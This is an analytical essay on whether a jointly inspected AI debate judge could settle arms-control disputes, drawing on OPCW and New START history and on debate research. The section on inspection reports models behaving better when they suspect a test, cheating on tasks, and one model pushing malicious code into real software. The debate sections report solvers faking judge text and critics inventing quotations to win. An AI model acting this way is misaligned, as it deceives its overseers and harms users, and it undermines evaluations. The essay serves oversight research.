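The United States and China are now designing a forum of their own. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for notifying the other side and review incidents. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

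New START suggests that the last condition matters most. The BCC had regular meetings and a narrow scope, but these did not keep Russia in it. Godek and Elmgren's own model is a set of talks between the American and Chinese militaries about encounters at sea. China also withdrew from these, cancelling them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, but it returned in April 2024. That record is still better than the BCC's. Preventing collisions is useful to both navies even when their governments are barely speaking, and it does not require anyone to admit a violation. Duffy and Loukiantzev likewise count the Soviet-American talks on incidents at sea, along with the SCC, among the mechanisms that resolved problems productively.

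A machine debate might therefore last longer if it grew out of such a body and began with practical questions, such as whether an event met the agreed definition of an incident. The governments would then have some experience of the judge before they had to trust it with an accusation. The risk is that they would never use it for anything beyond those practical questions.

### Judging an absent party

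A treaty could have the judge decide without a side that stays away, as courts already do. The statute of the International Court of Justice lets the court rule against a state that fails to appear, if it is satisfied that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The United States walked out of a case Nicaragua had brought over American support for rebels there, lost it in June 1986 and rejected the ruling. China never took part in a case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the award against it in 2016.

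When one party walks out, a machine judge also loses the opponent who was supposed to find the weak step in the other side's argument. The procedure becomes consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer unopposed. Unlike a diplomat, a debater can stay when its government leaves. The treaty could require each state to deposit a debater and a file of evidence in advance, and let them remain in use after a walkout. The judge would then at least hear an opposing case. But the file would soon be out of date, the absent government would disown whatever its debater conceded, and a computer that needs both sides' keys would not start with only one.

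Governments could also use the machinery as a new excuse to leave. Russia could cite health rules for only so long, but a government that wanted to avoid a debate could demand to inspect the judge again after every software update, or claim to have found a flaw in the chips. The other side might need months to disprove the objection. This tactic would be less useful if re-inspections followed a fixed timetable and the previous version of the judge stayed in service until they were finished, but that would not help if the flaw was real.

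When one party is absent, a judge should rule against it only on what the record shows. A judge could easily have found from the New START record for 2024 that Russia had failed to attend meetings and send data, because those duties were clear and nobody disputed the facts. But it should have answered "not shown" on whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. Treating Russia's absence as proof of guilt would have punished it for a violation that even the American government could not establish.

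A default verdict against a party that has walked out might persuade undecided countries, or help the remaining party justify withholding its own data. The United States justified withholding its data in 2023 without any judge. Walkouts would also be a problem for a machine debate, because a verdict cannot in practice constrain a government that has stopped taking part.

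## Choosing a judge both sides accept

A government has less reason to walk out if it trusts whoever decides. The bilateral commissions had no judge. That ruled out complaints about a biased judge, but it also meant that neither side ever had to accept a finding it disliked. The table compares the commissions with the OPCW and a machine judge.

| | No judge | Voting states | Jointly inspected machine |
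|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SCC, JCIC, SVC, BCC | OPCW | None yet |
| Who makes the finding | Each government, for itself | Member governments, by a two-thirds vote | The model, for both sides |
| Can the accused block it? | Yes | Only with enough allies | Only by refusing to accept the judge or take part |
| Standard of proof | Each government's own | Each voter's own | Whatever the two governments write down |

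The OPCW's handling of Salisbury and Syria shows how accused states and their allies treat a judge they cannot control.

### Salisbury: a vote on who investigates

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for technical help. Four laboratories analysed the samples, according to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018). The organisation sent its report to Britain and then, at Britain's request, to every member.

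Russia had no part in this work, and Britain had refused its demand for samples, according to The Wire's *India opts to be neutral as UK and Russia continue to spar*. On 4 April Russia asked the Executive Council for a joint investigation, which Britain called a "perverse" attempt to escape blame, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018). The proposal got 6 votes, with 15 against and 17 abstentions. Two members were absent and one was not entitled to vote, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* (2018). The convention requires two thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28, for a decision of substance, so Russia would have lost even if every abstainer had voted yes.

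The Council voted eight days before the OPCW issued its report, so members argued about who should examine the evidence without having seen the results. Governments had good reason to reject the proposal, which would have made Russia, the suspect, a co-investigator. But Russia could fairly complain that it was unable to test the samples on which others would judge it. A machine debate could address that complaint by letting the accused's debater examine all the evidence without giving the accused any control over how investigators collect it.

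The laboratories could identify the chemical but not the poisoner. When the members condemned the attack that June, they did not name Russia.

### Letting investigators name the culprit

In Syria, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could report that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW ran with the United Nations, was responsible for naming the culprits. It blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and it blamed the Islamic State group for two others. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal in November 2017, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

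Sanders-Zakre (2018) explains in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* that Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special session of the Conference. The session met in June 2018 and considered a British draft that would let the OPCW name culprits. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that members defeated five amendments and passed the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The draft needed two thirds of members "present and voting", which excludes abstainers, and it won 77 per cent of the 106 votes cast. If abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62 per cent and it would have failed.

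The resulting decision, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not already covered. Elsewhere, OPCW experts could help identify a perpetrator only if the government investigating an attack on its own territory asked them to. The decision set no standard of proof.

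The new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) had to choose its own standard of proof. Its first report, in April 2020, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. UN commissions of inquiry often use this standard. It requires enough reliable information for a sensible person to believe the claim, and lawyers usually rank it well below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team added that it was not a court and had no authority to make a final ruling that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

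That step was up to governments. In July 2020 the Council condemned the attacks covered by the IIT's finding, which Diplomat Magazine (2020) lists. It gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made them. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Syria was the first member to receive this penalty, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The 87 votes in favour were a large majority of those cast, but they came from only 45 per cent of the membership.

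### Attacking the investigators

Syria and Russia denied the findings. They also objected that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, a power they said belonged to the UN Security Council. They argued that the majority had therefore amended the treaty by an ordinary vote. Supporters replied that Article VIII lets the Conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" within the convention's scope and tells it to review compliance. The text is broad enough to support them. Still, Syria had joined in 2013, when the OPCW had no team to assign blame, and the members created one after the attacks had begun.

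The other objection was to the investigators' methods. They had not visited Ltamenah, and much of their material had come through witnesses and organisations in areas hostile to the government, so Syria and Russia questioned who had handled it. The IIT replied that it had compared independent sources and that the sarin's chemical make-up matched what Syria's own production process would leave behind. Syria's criticism of the missing site visit was also much less fair because it had refused to deal with the team and had kept it out.

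Russia then turned against the institution. It compared the OPCW to a sinking ship after the June 2018 vote, according to Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018). That November, a Russian-backed attempt to limit the new powers failed by 82 votes to 30. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia and its allies were also challenging the organisation's budget, which members usually passed by consensus.

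Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, said Russia would never accept an investigation "unless it comes up with an answer Russia likes". The history of the Joint Investigative Mechanism partly supports this. Russia voted to create it in 2015 and rejected it in 2017, although its purpose had not changed. But Russia also agreed to extend it in November 2016, after its first findings against Syria, so Russia did not always reject the investigators after an unfavorable finding.

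Staff are another target. In an assessment leaked in 2019, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson judged that two gas cylinders at Douma had probably been placed by hand. The organisation's official report had concluded that they probably fell from the air, and Russia said managers had suppressed the truth. An OPCW inquiry found in 2020 that Henderson and another former inspector had breached confidentiality, but this did not answer the engineering argument. The IIT gave a better answer in January 2023, when it published further analysis and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

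A losing side that cannot convincingly discredit the evidence will attack the judge's mandate or staff. Two governments setting up a machine judge should agree on its powers and fund it several years in advance, before either has a case to lose. They should also decide how to publish dissent, because leaked dissent looks as if someone tried to hide it.

### Syria after Assad

The suspension did not change the Assad government's behaviour, but the next government let inspectors in. In an October 2025 decision published by the OPCW, the Council welcomed the new government's commitment to eliminate what remained of the old chemical weapons programme.

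On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), said that 66 other members had sponsored its draft. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, reports that this time the Council decided by consensus. According to DW, the official reason was a "significant change in circumstances". The Council also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile at a site north of Damascus.

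The undeclared munitions that inspectors found in May 2026 support the claim in the earlier case that Syria had not declared everything, but they do not show who attacked Ltamenah. The earlier findings were also useful because they were on record when a government willing to act on them took power, which their supporters could hardly have planned. People might wait as long to act on a machine's verdict. In a treaty between two nuclear powers, though, nobody can count on a change of government, and there may be no third countries to impose a penalty in the meantime.

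### What two governments could inspect

A judge that both governments could inspect would avoid the main weakness of a vote among states, which is that every voter has allies.

1. **The training record.** This includes the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors could pick a stretch of training at random, run it again from one saved copy and see whether they arrive at the next. The result may differ slightly because of the hardware, so they would need to agree how large a difference is acceptable.
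2. **The weights.** A matching fingerprint shows that the judge at the debate is the one both governments approved, but it doesn't explain how the judge decides.
3. **Shared test cases.** Both governments write disputes with known answers, then swap the countries' names and every other clue to identity. The verdict should follow the facts. If it does so in 3,000 swapped pairs drawn at random, the governments can be 95 per cent confident that the judge's favouritism affects fewer than one in 1,000 cases of that kind.
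4. **Identical copies.** Each government runs the same judge on its own computer, with the same input and settings. Different verdicts would reveal a fault or tampering. Identical verdicts would not rule out a bias, because both copies would share it.

The fourth check is risky because a government that takes a copy of the judge home can train its debater against that copy millions of times, until the debater finds arguments that the model accepts whether or not they are true. Human advocates study judges too, but they cannot rehearse in front of an exact copy of one. It is safer for each government to bring its own computer to a guarded building and leave the judge there. This would limit them to fewer tests, but that seems acceptable.

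These checks require more access than outsiders normally get today. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the AI company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither, and the reviewers expect better terms in future. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that AI companies' disclosures about whether others can monitor their models rest largely on the companies' own tests. Rival states would not accept a judge who had to rely on one side's account of itself and whose findings that side could veto or redact.

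### What inspection cannot yet show

Even full access would not settle whether the judge behaves the same way in a real case as in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment test. This suspicion does no harm if the model behaves as it otherwise would. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic as reporting that signs of this awareness inside the model were connected to one of its choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for the company's Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the figure does not show which way the choices changed or by how much.

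peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. The model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If a treaty judge behaved like this, the two governments would approve it after tests in which it behaved better than it would in a real dispute.

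Inspectors might also disagree about what they had seen. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into software used by real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in reruns the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. Hostile governments would have far more reason than these two cooperating organisations to read the same results differently.

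Reading the judge's written reasoning is no substitute, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of an AI tutor and concludes that the evidence would not justify presenting its written reasoning as a faithful account of its computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) says companies can provide access to such reasoning now, but rates it a weak defence against an adversary. The text may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening,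 some faster than they had expected.

Nobody can currently look inside a capable model and certify that it is impartial. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now focuses on research that could help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change of course at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Inspection also cannot rule out a hidden flaw that somebody planted during training, a danger that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers under deliberately engineered misalignment.

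Most of this evidence concerns powerful models that act on their own for long periods, but a treaty judge need not be that kind of model. Debate is meant to work with a judge weaker than the debaters. The governments could choose an older, smaller model that is worse at recognising when it is being tested and has to write out its reasoning to perform well, and then never update it. Such a judge would be easier to inspect but probably also easier to fool.

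The two sides could also hide the real case from the judge. The sealed computer might, for example, give the judge 50 disputes in the same format, 49 of them invented, and release only the verdict on the real one. If the judge can't tell which dispute is real, it can't treat that one differently. It would be hard to invent convincing satellite data, and to disguise a dispute that newspapers have already covered.

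### What the loser could still say

A government that had accepted a model as judge could still dispute the ruling after losing. It could cite a respectable technical literature, much of it by the people who build such models, and say truthfully that nobody can show why the judge decided as it did. It could also try to discredit the judge's engineers, as Russia did with the OPCW's managers.

A treaty could limit these objections by listing the permitted grounds for a challenge in advance, such as a wrong fingerprint or a verdict that changes when the computer reruns the case with the countries' identities swapped. Both are quick to check, and neither requires anyone to explain how the model reached its verdict. General doubts about AI would not be on the list, because both governments would have known about them when they signed. A losing government could still raise them, but third countries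 could see that it was breaking the terms it had agreed to.

### One judge or several

Courts often use panels because judges make mistakes. Suppose each machine judge on a panel is again right nine times in ten, and that the judges make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Real violations found | Innocent parties wrongly found in violation |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% |
| Three judges, majority | 97.2% | 2.8% |
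| Three judges, unanimous | 72.9% | 0.1% |

The panel's advantage over a single judge depends on the judges making independent errors. Three copies of one model would make the same mistakes, so they would be no better than one. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share many errors too. The governments could measure this overlap by counting how often two judges are wrong on the same test case.

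The International Court of Justice lets a party with none of its nationals on the bench choose a judge for the case. If two states each supplied one machine judge to a panel and agreed on a third, their own judges might cancel each other out and leave the third to decide. The states would then have to inspect three judges even though only one effectively decided the case. The one advantage is that a state might think hard about a defeat if its own judge had voted against it.

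A better panel would have three different models, all jointly inspected, with no seat belonging to either state. The computer should release only the panel's decision, because disclosing a two-to-one split would reveal more about the evidence and give the losing state a dissent to quote.

### Who decides how sure is sure enough

OPCW investigators chose "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof because the governments that created the team had not set one. The governments then voted without a common standard. A machine judge would need a standard before its first case, and the two states would have to set it themselves. If they left it to the engineers, the losing state could easily challenge the judge's mandate.

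The right level depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the violation is real. A finding of violation risks a false accusation, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false accusation. A finding of no violation risks missing a real one, with an expected cost of *p* times the harm of a miss. The first is the smaller risk when

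*p* > harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of a miss).

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the judge should find a violation only when the probability of one is above 90 per cent. If the only consequence is an inspection, and a needless inspection does a fifth of the harm of a missed violation, a probability of about 17 per cent is enough. A treaty could therefore sensibly set a separate standard of proof for each consequence a verdict can trigger.

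A judge's probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the claims it rates at 90 per cent are true. Too few real compliance disputes have known answers to check this. In 20 disputes, a perfectly calibrated judge that was always 90 per cent sure could easily be right 16 times or all 20. The governments would have to test the judge mostly on invented cases and hope that real ones are similar.

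Governments would also disagree about the harms. A government with good satellites expects to do most of the accusing and will want a low standard of proof. A government that plans to cheat will want a high standard, but so will an honest one that fears forged evidence. Bargaining over the standard therefore won't reveal who intends to comply.

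## How often a judge picks the true side: debate theory and experiments

A standard of proof only helps if the judge can tell true claims from false ones. The calculations above assumed a judge who is right nine times in ten. In two recent experiments, people who had followed a debate between AI systems picked the true answer about 58 per cent of the time in one and about 70 per cent in the other. Judges do much better in debate theory, but the theory assumes that the debaters argue perfectly and that the judge never gets the last check wrong.

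### What the 2018 theorem promises

Suppose two players disagree about whether the player who moves first in a board game can force a win within 50 moves. A judge who knows only the rules could never check every possible game. But the players can settle the question by playing, with the one who believes in the forced win moving first. If the claim is true and both play perfectly, the first player wins, and the judge only has to recognise a won position.

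Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters argue in this way. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe.

As in the prime-counting example, one check is enough because a false conclusion always rests on at least one false premise, and the honest debater can keep pointing to one. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument goes six levels deep, the judge checks only one of the million facts at the bottom.

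Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may never find a winning argument even when one exists. In their model, the debaters don't know at first which arguments the judge accepts, and have to learn this one verdict at a time. They constructed some problems that opposed debaters cannot learn to answer but cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes, and others on which each wrong verdict leads to many wrong answers. In comparable forms of machine learning without debate, a learner can bring its error rate down towards the rate of errors in its feedback. These specially built problems show that the 2018 theorem can't guarantee that debate training succeeds, though they don't show that it usually fails.

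### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The honest debater also has to know which premise is false. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions a debater that breaks simple arithmetic into sub-claims about discrete logarithms, which can take impossibly long to calculate for large numbers. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which sub-claim is false, so it has to guess. If it picks a true one, the judge sees that it is correct, and the liar wins. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

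Treaty evidence could produce obfuscated arguments without clever mathematics. An accuser might calculate a missile's range from radar data in 400 steps. The accused state built the missile and knows its true range is shorter, but its debater may not find the mistake. If only one step is wrong and the debater picks one step at random, it has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the error.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, deals with this by making one debater write out every step of a procedure agreed in advance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version for steps that depend on human judgement:

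1. At each step, the first debater states how likely a human would be to answer yes.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which turns that probability into a yes or no for the next step to build on.
3. The opponent can stop the debate as soon as it thinks a stated probability is wrong.
4. The judge then checks only that step, by collecting independent human answers and comparing their average with the stated probability.
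5. If the opponent never objects, the last step's answer stands.

A flaw can't stay hidden, because the opponent can repeat every step. But the debaters have to carry out the whole procedure, so it must be short enough for an AI system to finish.

Holland and colleagues reproduce a formula that calls for about 20 million human answers to check a single step, even if an error in that step doesn't grow on its way to the conclusion. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than practice requires. Still, a treaty judge would do better with a final question that someone can settle by measurement.

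The same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 for questions whose full procedure is too long to carry out. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the sub-claim whose probability it disputes most and splits that one, repeating the process until a judge can check what is left. The estimator has to give sensible probabilities but doesn't have to find a flaw in the argument, so the prover gains nothing by hiding one where neither debater can find it.

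The guarantee requires stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts don't overturn the conclusion. It also holds only on average over many questions, so it would give little assurance to two governments with a single dispute. Guan and Hou tried to train such a pair of debaters on questions about long texts, but the debaters learned to exploit the estimator or to say nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But their models had only about a billion parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about what much larger ones could learn.

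### Counting the checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the procedure so that the opponent no longer has to give probabilities. Instead, the opponent either shows that the argument depends too heavily on individual sub-claims, in which case the first debater loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for further debate.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The first debater says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. A random pick from the 66 therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the verdict on each paper depends in turn on 99 smaller claims with a similar margin, the chance falls to one in 16, but the debaters can repeat the whole debate enough times to almost certainly expose a lie.

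| Levels of sub-claims | Checks needed to examine everything | Repeated debates, with one check each, for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 |

If the first debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false one would change the answer. The opponent would have to check all 50, so the protocol lets it object to the argument instead.

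Unlike prover–estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement, without examining how that judgement is reached.

A treaty charge is usually the sensitive kind of argument, which fails if any one of its claims is false. To show that Russia's 9M729 broke the INF Treaty, the United States had to prove that a missile flew more than 500 kilometres, that a missile was launched from a vehicle, and that both events involved the same missile. If each of these claims depends on three more, and each of those on another three, there are 27 claims at the bottom, and a random pick may have only one chance in 27 of finding a false one. The protocol then saves no work compared with checking everything.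 A denial takes much less work to check, because the accused only has to identify one false claim.

A strict limit on sensitivity could therefore make an accuser lose even when its charge is true. The accuser could offer several independent pieces of evidence for each link, so that no single error would matter, but it would then have to reveal more of its secrets to the judge. It would be fairer to set the limit for each treaty clause according to how many things the accuser has to prove.

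### What happened with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program checked the debaters' quotations against the text. Debate made weaker judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to win such debates and found that the judge's accuracy improved slightly.

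Debate helped less in studies where the judge could read the story too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters giving the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see. Debate may therefore help less in treaty disputes, where a judge running on a sealed computer could read all the evidence itself. The accusing and accused states also have no neutral program to confirm that a radar record is genuine.

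Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without the hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. About half the judges in each version started with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic debate, two copies of the same AI model argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and each person judged one debate.

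Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, and collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The adviser in the consultancy sessions argued for the right answer about half the time.

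| Human judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views only | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views only | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The 16-point rise in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, not 507, and that group started ten points below the consultancy group. The two groups finished nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce at this size. Rahman and colleagues' result is firmer because the groups started close together and the ten-point difference at the end was statistically significant, though not among sceptics alone.

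Seventy per cent accuracy is also low for a treaty judge. If the judge were equally accurate for guilty and innocent parties, and half of 100 government charges were true, it would convict 35 guilty parties and 15 innocent ones. If two of 100 scheduled debates involved real violations, it would wrongly find violations in about 29 of the others.

A judge could say "not shown" whenever it was not confident in an answer. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers given with at least 85 per cent confidence, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but this excluded nearly three quarters of the answers. A treaty judge this cautious would leave most disputes to the governments.

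In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy experiment, where judges heard only one side, just over half of the judges who started with the true answer changed their minds when the adviser argued for a false one. A government that stayed away from a debate could likewise lose a case that the judge would otherwise have decided in its favour.

Style affects verdicts even when both sides attend. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In some versions, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any one trick. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated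 debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, although a government would also choose whatever worked best.

### AI judges are less predictable

A jointly inspected judge would be a machine, and Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 per cent without debate to 90.4 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of these judges probably knew many of the facts already, which left the better ones little room to improve. Treaty evidence would be new to the judge, so debate might help it more.

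Debate also strengthened some false beliefs. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent afterwards. A treaty judge that had absorbed one country's view of history could have the same problem.

The evidence on panels supports a simple vote without discussion. When panels of three copies of one model had to reach consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges who alone had the right answer abandoned it more often than judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion did help panels of different models, though. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve results, as one would expect if the judges shared many of their errors.

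In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) partly explain why debate helps some AI judges. They tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One AI system proposed a solution and a critic said whether it agreed. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three pairs and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them.

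Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A treaty debate might therefore need fewer rounds than debate's inventors expected, at least for facts that the judge can check. However, the critic was free to agree, and a state's debater usually would not be.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but governments could test for both conditions before they accept a judge. In a later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and concluded that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate. An old, small model chosen because it is easier to inspect might fall below that level.

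### Training debaters to win

Governments would send trained debaters, so experiments that train the debating models are relevant here. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue, as a critic, that the solutions were wrong. A weaker, fixed model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was its share *r* of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

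Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

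This result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer objections. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They used limits of up to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle mistake. In a separate experiment they describe, solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

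The critic's instructions made little difference. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against them, but both groups learned to quibble because training rewarded both for winning. When the judge was weaker, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. So a government's promise that it had told its debater to be honest would mean little if it had trained the debater to win. The sealed computer should at least check every quotation against the files.

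Two preliminary results raise problems for the treaty version. Debate training did no better than training without a critic when the critic was a fixed model that didn't learn alongside the solver. Rival states would probably train their debaters separately, each against a stand-in for the other side. Debate training also did no better when the judge could declare a draw, and "not shown" and "undefined" are both draws of a kind. The governments could require the judge to pick a winner during training and allow the other answers only in real disputes, but the debaters would then have trained under different rules from those used in real disputes.

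### Where treaty disputes differ from the experiments

None of these experiments involved a sovereign state or a real secret, so they can't show whether a government would hand over a damaging file, how it would react to losing, or what a debater could do if an intelligence agency had spent years preparing the case. The researchers also knew the right answers, and both debaters usually had the same evidence. Each of these conditions makes it easier for the true side to win.

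Carro and colleagues used copies of one model as debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained the same model for both roles. Two states' debaters could differ more in skill, because the states would have different models, data and budgets. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models have an advantage when their assigned side matches their beliefs. This would favor the true side if both models started with accurate beliefs, but a government could train its debater to believe the national position. The two states could instead use copies of one jointly inspected debater and give each copy its own side's files. They would have to agree not to use their best systems, and the state with the better one would give up more.

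Earlier work had found that judges could favour whichever debater spoke second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time. A treaty debate could do the same without extra resources.

The accused state usually knows what happened, while the accuser has fragments from satellites and intercepted signals. If the accused is lying, its opponent may know too little to say which part of its account is false. Li and colleagues' protocol is promising here because the opponent can pick a sub-claim at random without knowing which one is false, provided that somebody can then check it.

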